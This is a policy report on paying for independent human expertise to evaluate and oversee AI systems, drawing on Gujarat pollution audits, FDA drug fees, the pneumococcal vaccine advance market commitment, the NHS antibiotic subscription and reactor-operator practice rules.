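| Amazon | about $200 billion | $100 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $88–93 million |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $58–68 million |
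| Total | $490–520 billion | $245–260 million |

The largest contribution would double. These three companies alone would supply about $250 million a year, around 70 times the yearly value of the European AI Office's tender. But both calculations use total capital spending, which for Amazon includes warehouses. If only half of that spending were for general-purpose AI, the contributions would be half as large.

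Capital spending is also a poor guide to who develops the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and rent doesn't count as capital spending. If the fund based its charges on capital spending, Amazon would pay the charge for a data centre that Anthropic uses, while Anthropic might pay very little. The fund could instead charge developers for the computing power they use, whether they own or rent it, as long as it didn't charge two companies for the same data centre.

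### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the principle in Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there had been required since 1996 to hire a private firm to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

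The reports were still very unreliable. The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at plants under this system. Auditors had reported particle levels in chimney gas above the legal limit at 7% of the plants, but the engineers found levels above it at 59%. Plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors presumably hadn't taken all the measurements.

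The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
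4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement.

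About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group explain part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

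The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool with its higher fee, the repeat measurements and the accuracy pay, because the same plants got all four. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take both the fixed fee and a bribe.

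### Applying the result to AI

Koivula and Tlaie's fund would have a central pool and choose the assessors, but their plan includes neither random repeat checks nor pay for accuracy. Two of its other safeguards, qualification rules and rotation, already existed in Gujarat and had not prevented false reports. Paying a second team to repeat a fifth of the assessments would raise the fund's costs by about 20%, but the Gujarat result would then be much stronger evidence for the fund.

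Repeat checks are harder for AI, though, because two honest virologists may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. One solution would be to ask a developer to plant a known fault in a test version of its model and see whether the assessors find it.

Random assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues named six outside evaluators of severe AI risks, which specialised in different dangers, though they did not claim the list was complete. If only two teams can assess biological risks, a developer will soon be assigned the same one again.

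The experiment also didn't test whether paying into a fund gives companies influence over it, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. Drug company fees provide better evidence on that.

### How American drug fees work

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. The agency pools the fees, so companies don't buy their own reviews. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency sets the fees each year to reach a revenue target, which it calculates by adjusting the previous year's target for inflation, workload and other costs. The target for fiscal year 2025 was $1.479 billion.

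Only 20% of the FDA's fee revenue target comes from fees for new applications. The other 80% comes from annual fees on drugs already on the market, which makes the income much steadier. In fiscal year 2024, application fees fell 25% short of the estimate, but total fees fell short by only 0.12%. The FDA also tries to keep enough in reserve to cover 10 to 14 weeks of spending. An AI fund could charge developers every year instead of whenever they release a model, so that assessors have income between releases.

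In fiscal year 2025, fees covered 77% of the cost of drug review and taxpayers covered the rest. Together they paid for the equivalent of 5,153 people working full time for the year, at about $341,000 per person, including rent and support services. At the same cost, $250 million a year would pay for about 730 people to assess AI, roughly five times the staff of the European AI Office.

### Speed and independence at the FDA

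According to *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, the FDA increased its drug review staff from about 1,300 to 2,300 in the first decade of the fees, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months to 14. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

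But the fees came with deadlines for reviewing drugs, and the FDA risked losing fee income if it missed too many. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals bunched up just before these deadlines. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 3.3 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with other drugs.

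Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is imprecise. Reviewers may also take longer over difficult drugs, which could push risky ones towards the deadline. The researchers adjusted for the disease and for how new the treatment was, but that may not fully correct for this. The overall withdrawal rate changed much less. GAO counted six withdrawals among 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, and nine among 259 in the eight years after.

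If the deadlines did harm safety, the cause was what companies received in return for the fees. A fund could accept money without making such a bargain, though it might struggle to refuse one. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article calling for reform of the FDA, describes how the agency promises a list of improvements before each renewal of the fees. The latest list includes earlier and more frequent contact with companies. The biotechnology industry's trade association points out that the current law expires on 30 September 2027, and that the FDA can't collect fees after that unless Congress renews it (BIO (2026)). An AI levy with no expiry date would give developers fewer chances to bargain over how assessors work.

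### Legal duties and the demand for experts

Drug companies pay the FDA because they can't sell without its approval. Most AI developers don't need anyone's approval, so they can choose how much checking to buy. A legal duty can create demand that doesn't depend on their goodwill.

The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. In most cases where a system identifies someone at a distance, it also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

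A hospital could meet this duty by naming a doctor it already employs, and the Act doesn't specify how many hours the doctor should spend on oversight. As in Gujarat, a legal duty may create demand for cheap paperwork instead of careful checking.

The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers can therefore put off training overseers, and anyone thinking of specialising in this work has to guess whether the dates will move again.

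The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own tests. They don't have to if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception weakens the duty when experts are scarce. Developers also choose and pay the evaluators, the arrangement Koivula and Tlaie want to replace.

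### No levy for assessment so far

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted an AI levy to pay for independent assessment. Politicians and companies have proposed several AI taxes, but for other purposes. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies a fraction of a cent per unit of data they process and putting the money into a public investment fund (Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*). In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that certain AI companies hand over half of their equity to a similar fund (Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*). The head of the French developer Mistral wants a levy on AI companies' revenue in Europe to support culture (ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*).

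The UK has announced a fund for AI assurance, which includes testing whether systems are trustworthy. The government is supplying the fund's £11 million, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025).

### Companies may cut their own spending

A developer that has to pay into a fund may stop hiring assessors itself. Suppose it spends $30 million a year on outside red-teaming and then has to contribute $100 million. If it cancels the red-teaming, total spending on experts rises by only $70 million. The developer might also lose early warnings, since the experts it hired could test a model while there was still time to change it. The fund's assessors might see a model only when it was nearly finished.

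American law tries to prevent a similar problem with drug fees. The FDA can collect these fees only if it spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review. The minimum was $288 million in fiscal year 2025, and the agency spent $399 million.

This rule protected drug review but may have hurt the FDA's other work. GAO found that staffing for everything else, including food safety and medical devices, fell from 7,736 full-time posts in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000. FDA officials blamed the spending minimum and pay rises that Congress hadn't funded. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors, adds that the fees give Congress less reason to fund the agency.

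An AI levy could require developers to maintain their existing spending on outside experts. Developers would first have to disclose how much they spend, and they could still save money by moving experts from safety testing to other work.

### Companies may gain control of the fund

If five companies each gave $50 million to a voluntary fund, any one of them could cut the fund's budget by a fifth by withdrawing after a critical report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Assigning assessors at random would also help, because a manager who wanted to please a developer couldn't choose a lenient assessor for it.

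Neither measure would stop assessors from hoping for a job with a developer. FDA reviewers have a similar incentive, since drug companies pay experienced reviewers more. Between 1998 and 2000, 10.5% of the FDA's medical officers left each year, compared with 4.7% at the National Institutes of Health. A fund could offer higher salaries or make assessors wait before joining a company they had assessed, but a waiting period might discourage good people from applying.

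### Assessments without training

The fund could also spend all its money on existing experts. Requiring a track record in red-teaming would exclude beginners unless an established team took them on, and Koivula and Tlaie's proposal sets aside no money for this.

Even a well-funded system of expert jobs can neglect training, as the FDA's experience shows. The agency encouraged reviewers to spend about 20 days a year on training, professional development and mentoring, but those who reviewed biological products, such as vaccines, spent about 12 in 2000 and 2001. FDA officials told GAO that reviewers were skipping training to meet the deadlines. In a survey of drug and biotechnology companies in 2000, 27% said reviewers' lack of expertise was delaying approvals, up from 17% in 1995.

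An AI levy could reserve part of its income for training. If a trainee cost $100,000 a year, including supervision, 10% of a $250 million fund would support 250 trainees. Drug fees already include money for recruitment and retention, but only $4 million of the $1.479 billion target for 2025.

New posts may also take time to fill once they are funded. The FDA planned to add four reviewers to its main drug centre to handle a growing workload, but had hired one by the end of fiscal year 2025. The US government had frozen most civilian hiring for much of that year, and an independent fund could avoid that risk.

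## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment: promising to buy before the supply exists

An AI levy could pay hundreds of experts this year and still give a student no reason to expect work in ten years. Advance market commitments are meant for this kind of problem. The funder promises, before the supply exists, to buy a product or top up its price. The best-known example paid for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and it probably did more to increase production than to speed up research. A similar promise for AI evaluations might persuade existing experts to form larger teams, but it would not easily reach people who haven't started training.

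### The factory that nobody builds

Suppose a vaccine factory costs $300 million to build and can then make 100 million doses at $1 each. A health agency that buys for many poor countries values each dose at $10.

1. Before building, the company needs a price of at least $4 a dose, which is $3 for the factory and $1 for production.
2. Once the factory exists, the $300 million is gone whatever happens. The agency offers $2 a dose. The company loses $200 million if it accepts and $300 million if it refuses, so it accepts.

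A company that expects this won't build the factory, and the agency goes without vaccines worth $1 billion that would have cost $400 million. This is another form of the hold-up problem that vague prize targets create. The agency can solve it by promising at least $4 a dose before the company builds, as long as the company believes the promise.

The company might build anyway if it bargains well. Once the factory exists, the two sides have a gain of $9 per dose to divide, and the company needs only a third of that. But Kremer, Levin and Snyder point out in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that vaccine makers face political pressure to cut the price once a vaccine exists, and that poor countries have little money to spend on it.

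### How the pneumococcal commitment worked

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine already existed, but it covered the strains common in rich countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines that would suit poorer ones. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in those countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Gavi's *How it works* sets out the terms:

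1. The World Bank held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet, which made the promise more credible.
2. A published profile described the vaccine that poor countries needed, and an independent committee decided whether each product matched it.
3. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, invited offers. Each maker promised to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
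4. In return, the maker got the same share of the $1.5 billion, as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first 20% of its doses.

A maker that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, was therefore entitled to $375 million. It would earn $7 a dose at first and $3.50 later, an average of $4.25 over the 500 million doses.

The guarantee covered only a small share of the promised doses. UNICEF had to buy 20% of a contract's yearly doses in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For a maker that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, that is 13.5 million out of 300 million, or 4.5%. Sales of the rest depended on how many doses countries ordered. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists all the contracts.

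| Signed | Maker | Doses per year | Price cap when signed | Top-up money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
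| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

In 2013, Pfizer agreed to lower its price to $3.30 a dose from 2014, including for doses still due under its older contracts. In exchange, Gavi guaranteed payment for 80% of the doses contracted from 2013 to 2015 and sped up the top-up payments. Pfizer evidently thought more certain sales were worth a slightly lower price.

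UNICEF also held back part of the expected demand in each of the first four rounds, so that new makers would have something to compete for.

### Doses delivered and late competition

The consultancy Dalberg evaluated the whole scheme in Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). Yearly supply to the 73 eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million from 2016. By the end of 2020, UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses, and the makers had been promised $1.31 billion in top-ups. There were still serious shortages in the first three or four years, and some countries had to postpone their vaccination programmes.

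Competition came late, with Serum Institute entering the market in 2020, five years later than planned. It sold its vaccine for about 30% less than the lowest existing price. WHO approved another Indian vaccine, from Biological E, for purchase by UN agencies in 2025, according to NITAG Resource Center's *PCV vaccines comparison*. But countries don't automatically buy a cheaper vaccine. Stop Pneumonia's *SECURE PCV* (2026) reports that just nine low- and middle-income countries use the cheapest one, and that 67% of the world's one-year-olds had received three doses of some pneumococcal vaccine in 2024.

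### Did the commitment cause the increase?

Kremer, Levin and Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had risen only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have been vaccinated.

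This is one comparison between two vaccines for different diseases, and the three economists had advised on the design of the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed outside reviews of their paper, calls for checks on how robust the estimates are. The economists admit that there is no valid way to know what would have happened without the commitment. They argue that it was still worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption, because the vaccine was so cost-effective, at about $83 per year of healthy life saved.

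That argument overstates the case for the commitment, because the money had other uses. At $3.50 a dose, $1.31 billion would have bought 375 million more doses, enough for 125 million children. The commitment was the better choice only if manufacturers could not have supplied those doses. The early shortages suggest that they couldn't have, at least until 2015.

Dalberg found mixed effects. GSK and Pfizer spent about $500 million on extra capacity, and GSK said the commitment gave it the confidence to invest. But both companies had planned at least some of this expansion before the commitment launched. Five manufacturers told Dalberg that the commitment had not noticeably sped up their research on new vaccines. Even Serum Institute's vaccine is hard to credit to the commitment, because the company also received a Gates Foundation grant.

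The commitment's clearest effect was on packaging. Pfizer and GSK developed four-dose vials, which are cheaper and easier to keep cold, and one large manufacturer said it would probably not have done so without the commitment.

MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK and that their costs remained secret, though it accepts that supply capacity grew. The price may have been too high, since both companies kept selling after it fell. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little would have been a much worse mistake. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the makers would refuse $2.

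### Products close to market and far from it

In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), Kremer and colleagues build a model that helps explain this pattern. The pneumococcal vaccines were close to market, so most of the research was already done, but there weren't factories large enough to supply poor countries.

A simple top-up does little to get a larger factory built. Suppose a $100 million fund adds $1 to the price of each dose, and there is only one maker. With a factory that makes 10 million doses a year, the maker collects the whole fund in ten years. With a factory twice as large, it collects the same $100 million in five. The only benefit is getting the money sooner, and that disappears if the fund earns interest for the maker in the meantime. Strong competition would help, because makers would try to claim the money before their rivals did.

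The pneumococcal commitment avoided this problem by linking the money to promised capacity. A maker was entitled to another $7.5 million for each additional million doses a year it promised to supply. Kremer and colleagues show that a contract specifying the size of the factory could work even better.

A product far from market, such as a vaccine that nobody has invented yet, needs a larger subsidy because the company also has to pay for research. The funder has an advantage in negotiations, though, because neither side knows the production costs yet and the company can't exploit private knowledge of them. But it is hard to describe a good product years in advance, and a company might meet every written requirement with a vaccine that people don't want. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend that countries that use the vaccine pay a small part of the price, so that the subsidy goes only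 to products someone chooses to buy.

### Frontier's purchases of carbon removal

Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, has applied the idea to products that are further from being ready to sell. Its suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, for example by spreading crushed rock on fields. Frontier began in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. In June 2026, it added $915 million from buyers including Stripe, Google and Anthropic, according to its *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

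Most of the money goes into contracts under which members pay only when a supplier delivers (Frontier, *How to participate*). Under one of these contracts, buyers will pay the Canadian company NULIFE $44.2 million to remove 122,000 tons between 2026 and 2030 (Frontier, 2025). Frontier also makes smaller advance purchases from younger companies, and NULIFE started with one of these.

By October 2026, Frontier had contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, or $370 a ton, according to its *Progress* (2026). Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total, and more than two thirds of that had arrived since November 2025. Many contracts still have years to run, so the rest may still be delivered. But Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) acknowledges that many suppliers were late or delivered less than they had promised. The causes included equipment that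 performed worse at larger scale and slow checks by the registries that certify removals.

Frontier worries most about what happens after its money runs out. Gavi has new babies to vaccinate every year, but few companies need to buy carbon removal unless a law requires it. Frontier's new contracts will last eight to ten years, and it will favour places where government policy is likely to pay for removal by the time those contracts end.

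### Eight years of training as a sunk cost

A virologist who trains for eight years faces a similar problem to the vaccine maker. Suppose fees and lost earnings cost her $500,000, and she then works 1,600 hours a year. At 5% interest, she can recover the cost over a 30-year career if the training raises her pay by about $20 an hour. If demand lasts only five years, she needs a raise of $72 an hour. But once she has trained, a buyer only has to offer slightly more than her next-best job pays.

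AI developers can't push a virologist's pay down very far as long as universities, hospitals and drug companies also want to hire her. The risk grows if AI shrinks those other jobs and leaves her with a few large employers. She would then face both of the vaccine maker's fears, that demand will vanish and that the remaining buyers will set the price.

Existing experts are like a vaccine close to market, while students are like one that hasn't been invented yet. The experts already have the skill but lack the capacity to use it, such as teams ready to evaluate a model.

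### An illustrative $50 million pledge

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an advance market commitment for expert evaluation of AI. The closest is Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund, but it includes no advance commitment to buy from anyone who meets a standard. The following design is therefore an illustration, and its figures are assumptions.

| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Expert evaluations |
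|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $1.5 billion | $50 million |
| Top-up | $3.50 on about 20% of doses | $100,000 on each of 500 evaluations |
| Buyer's own payment | At most $3.50 a dose | $60,000 an evaluation |
| Target supply | 200 million doses a year | 100 evaluations a year |
| Length of supply contracts | Ten years | Five years |

The buyers might be hospitals, insurers or regulators that want to know whether an AI system is safe to use. If each evaluation takes 800 hours of expert work, 100 evaluations a year would provide about 50 full-time jobs. The supplier would receive $160,000 per evaluation, or $200 an hour. If it paid the experts two thirds of that, as Mercor does, they would earn $133 an hour, above the $90 median for red-teaming on the training platforms.

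The pledge should be tied to capacity, as it was for vaccines. Otherwise one supplier with a small team could do 20 evaluations a year and collect the whole $50 million over 25 years. Under a capacity-based pledge, a supplier that promised 20 a year for five years could reserve a fifth of the fund, or $10 million, and would lose the unspent part if it failed to deliver.

The pneumococcal price cap would work badly for evaluations. A vaccine factory keeps making cheap doses after the top-ups end, but an expert's hour doesn't get cheaper. At $60,000 an evaluation, experts would earn $50 an hour, and many would leave. To pay them $90 an hour, buyers would have to spend $108,000, 80% more than before. Like Frontier, the funder would need some reason to expect this demand to last, such as a law requiring hospitals to have their AI systems evaluated.

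### What the funder would accept

Unlike doses of an approved vaccine, which are much the same, every evaluation is different. In February 2026, a network of government AI institutes agreed on principles for evaluation that include reproducibility and transparency, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). These principles could form part of a standard, but a supplier deciding whether to hire ten virologists needs to know exactly what will earn the $100,000.

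The funder could require suppliers to find a stated share of planted faults. It could also have a second team repeat one evaluation in five, as in the Gujarat pollution audits. At $160,000 each, the repeats would add an average of $32,000 to the cost of each accepted evaluation. If the money for repeats came out of the pledge, the pledge would cover 378 evaluations instead of 500.

Suppliers might also split one large study into five small ones and collect $500,000. Requiring the buyer to pay helps prevent this, since a hospital has little reason to pay five times for the same answer. But if the buyer and supplier cooperate, the supplier could secretly refund the $60,000, do $10,000 worth of work and keep $90,000 of the top-up. This would be especially tempting for a developer buying an evaluation of its own model, so developers' purchases shouldn't qualify.

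### AI-written evaluations

Suppose a supplier can use an AI system to write an evaluation for $1,000 that meets the standard. The supplier could offer the evaluation to hospitals almost free and still collect the $100,000, so the pledge might run out without paying for much expert work.

A funder that only wants good evaluations should welcome the cheaper method and reduce the top-up. One that wants to keep experts in practice could insist on human work, but that would be hard to enforce, because some contractors on the training platforms already use chatbots against the rules. Requiring timesheets would make the pledge pay for hours rather than skill.

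A better solution would be for the funder to promise to buy reviews from any panel of experts who had found enough planted errors in a supervised test taken without AI. The experts could use AI in their everyday work, but they would have to keep their own skills good enough to pass the test again each year. This would bring the commitment closer to a fixed fee for being ready.

### Getting the promise to students

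The vaccine makers that received the promise also made the investment and sold the product. A promise to buy expert evaluations would go to the supplier, but a student would have to invest in the training, and she would benefit only if the supplier was still hiring when she qualified. She might never hear of the promise. Dalberg found that few of the national officials who decided whether to adopt the pneumococcal vaccine knew about the commitment to buy it.

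The timing is wrong for her too. If the pledge paid for 100 evaluations a year from 2027, it would run out at the end of 2031, but a student who began eight years of training in 2027 wouldn't qualify until 2035. The funder could lock the money away until then, and at 4% interest, $50 million would grow to about $68 million. But the funder would have to decide now what will count as a useful evaluation in 2035, and resist spending the money on something more urgent before then. Kremer and colleagues show that if a donor can divert the fund to other purposes, the basic form of the commitment gives companies no reason to invest.

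A funder could also make the promise directly to students, for example by guaranteeing each one 200 hours of evaluation work a year at $150 an hour for ten years after qualifying. If the market paid $90 an hour, the fund would add $60, or $120,000 per person over the ten years, and $50 million would cover 416 people. If the market disappeared, the fund would owe each person $300,000, and the same $50 million would cover only 166. Students could rely on the guarantee only if it were limited to 166 people, because a collapse in demand is what they need protection against.

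Two hundred hours a year would let these experts spend most of their time in a laboratory or hospital, but they would still need money to live on while they trained. Serum Institute and NULIFE both received money up front and a promise of later sales, and students would probably need the same combination.

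## The UK antibiotic subscription and the rules for reactor operators: paying for readiness

The National Health Service (NHS) in England pays for two antibiotics by availability payment, a fixed fee that doesn't depend on use, because doctors should use them as little as possible. A similar fee could keep experts available between failures of an AI system. But unlike a drug, which can be stored for years, skill fades without use, so the fee would have to pay for practice. Rules for nuclear reactor operators are a rough guide to how much practice to fund. At that level, $10 million a year would keep about 500 experts in practice if they earned their living from other jobs.

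### Why payment by volume fails for a reserve antibiotic

The more doctors use an antibiotic, the sooner bacteria become resistant to it. Hospitals therefore want to save a new antibiotic for patients whom no other drug can help. This protects future patients but leaves the company that developed the antibiotic with few sales to pay for its research.

Suppose 500 patients a year need a new drug and a course costs £2,000. The company earns £1 million a year. If it persuaded doctors to prescribe the drug to 5,000 patients, most of whom would have recovered on an older one, it would earn £10 million and resistance would spread faster. A higher price would help pay for the research but also make overselling more tempting.

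NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, a guide for companies, says that companies would ideally develop and manufacture new antibiotics, then hold them in reserve until someone needed them. No company would do that if it were paid per dose. The guide adds that no new class of antibiotics has appeared since the 1980s.

Under a subscription, the NHS pays the same yearly fee whether doctors prescribe the drug to five patients or 5,000. The company therefore has no reason to push sales, and it is still paid if the drug goes unused.

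### How the NHS sets the fee

The pilot covered two already licensed drugs. Payments to Shionogi for cefiderocol and to Pfizer for ceftazidime with avibactam were due to start on 1 July 2022, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 20th June 2022* (2022).

NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the NHS, first estimated the value of each drug. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance* (2025) explains that this was difficult because the clinical trial evidence and national infection data were uncertain, and NICE had to model benefits 20 years ahead.

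The National Audit Office puts the cost of the two contracts at up to £10 million a year but does not make clear whether that is the total or the fee for each. The award notice, NHS England's *Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England* (2022), lists Pfizer's contract at £100 million over three years, or about £33 million a year, which is far above either reading. Perhaps the £100 million includes possible extensions, in which case it would match a fee of £10 million a year per drug for ten years.

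NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* describes a "more pragmatic approach" for the later scheme. An expert panel scores each drug against published criteria, and the score sets the fee.

| Share of the maximum score | Category | Yearly fee in England |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Breakthrough | £20 million |
| 70–79% | Critical | £15 million |
| 60–69% | Priority | £10 million |
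| 50–59% | Important | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No subscription | Ordinary sales only |

The bands are much simpler than a 20-year model, but payments jump sharply from one band to the next. A drug that goes from 79% to 80% earns another £5 million a year, or £75 million over the maximum 15-year contract.

The company has to guarantee supply, stop linking its sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales, and prove through an independent assessment that its manufacturing meets environmental standards. The first contract lasts three years, and the NHS can extend it by up to three years at a time. NHS England intends to keep extending until the drug loses its patent or regulatory protection, but it can move the drug to another band or end the contract if the drug becomes less valuable.

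### A slow start and no verdict yet

The later scheme covers all four UK nations. The National Audit Office reports an estimated value for the first tender of almost £1.9 billion over 16 years, or about £119 million a year. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* gives a similar figure of £100 million a year, with which the NHS could pay for five breakthrough drugs or twenty in the lowest band.

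The subscription scheme that will replace the pilot has yet to pay for any antibiotics. NHS England's guide describes the procurement as quick, taking six to eight months from advertisement to signed contracts. The tender opened in August 2024. A year later, the UK government expected to offer contracts in spring 2026, according to its progress report, *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025). The scheme will now start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). The pilot contracts keep running until the new ones are in place, but a similar delay in setting up a scheme for experts could mean that some leave their professions before it starts.

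The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) calls the subscription "world-leading", which is praise for the design, since the committee could not yet cite any new drugs. The health department's research arm plans to evaluate the scheme, and the National Audit Office has asked the government how it will track the results, including any effect on drug research.

The pilot covered two drugs that companies had already licensed, so it couldn't have caused their invention. Even the larger scheme may have little effect on research alone, because the UK is only 3% of the world market for these drugs. If every country paid in proportion to its market share, a UK fee of £10 million a year would correspond to about £330 million a year worldwide, but most countries don't offer such a fee. So far, the pilot has shown that a health service can write a subscription contract and that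 drug companies will sign it.

### An expert needed twice a year

A hospital's AI system might be so good that a toxicologist needs to check its advice only twice a year, but within hours. If the hospital pays her per case, she earns almost nothing from these checks and takes a job that leaves her unavailable. If it pays her for each error she reports, she has a reason to report trivial ones, just as a drug company has a reason to oversell. A fixed yearly fee avoids both problems, and the contract can require her to answer within two hours, much as the NHS requires a guaranteed supply.

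Unlike an antibiotic, which becomes less effective with use because of resistance, the toxicologist becomes less useful if she doesn't practice her skill. Gan and Gan cite research showing that unused skills fade faster in mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. If the hospital paid her only to stay reachable, after five years she might no longer have the skill it needed.

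Watching the AI system work may not keep her in practice either. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), "the act of being an overseer degrades the capacities oversight requires". So she probably needs to work through some cases on her own before seeing the system's answer.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear power has a similar problem, because a reactor operator has to be ready for emergencies that may never happen. Gan and Gan set out the American rules. To keep an active licence, an operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take a yearly test of their operating skill and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary.

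Operators must work at least 56 or 60 hours a quarter, a little over four hours a week. The regulator chose that minimum for reactors, and nobody knows whether virologists or lawyers would need more or less. But the combination of rules seems sensible for any rarely needed skill. Ordinary shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, simulator training covers events too rare or dangerous to practise on a real reactor, and the yearly test may catch operators who need more than both.

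Airline pilots have a lighter rule. To fly passengers, they must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The rule is easy to check, but it covers only a small part of what a pilot does when the automation fails.

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged more manual flying because it was concerned about pilots' errors when flying manually. But in 2016, government auditors found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who rely on automation stay proficient in manual flight, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

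A funder of AI oversight could easily repeat this mistake. A hospital might report that its doctors had done 56 hours of "independent review" in a quarter when they had spent most of it approving the AI system's answers. The contract would need to require a yearly test and a record of which cases each doctor completed before seeing the system's answer.

Simulated cases could provide some of the practice. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases in ordinary work.

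### Subsidising the ordinary job

The nuclear regulator can require operators to practice at little cost because power plants need them on shift anyway. If AI takes over most of a profession's routine work, a practice requirement will push people out of the profession unless somebody pays for the hours they spend practicing.

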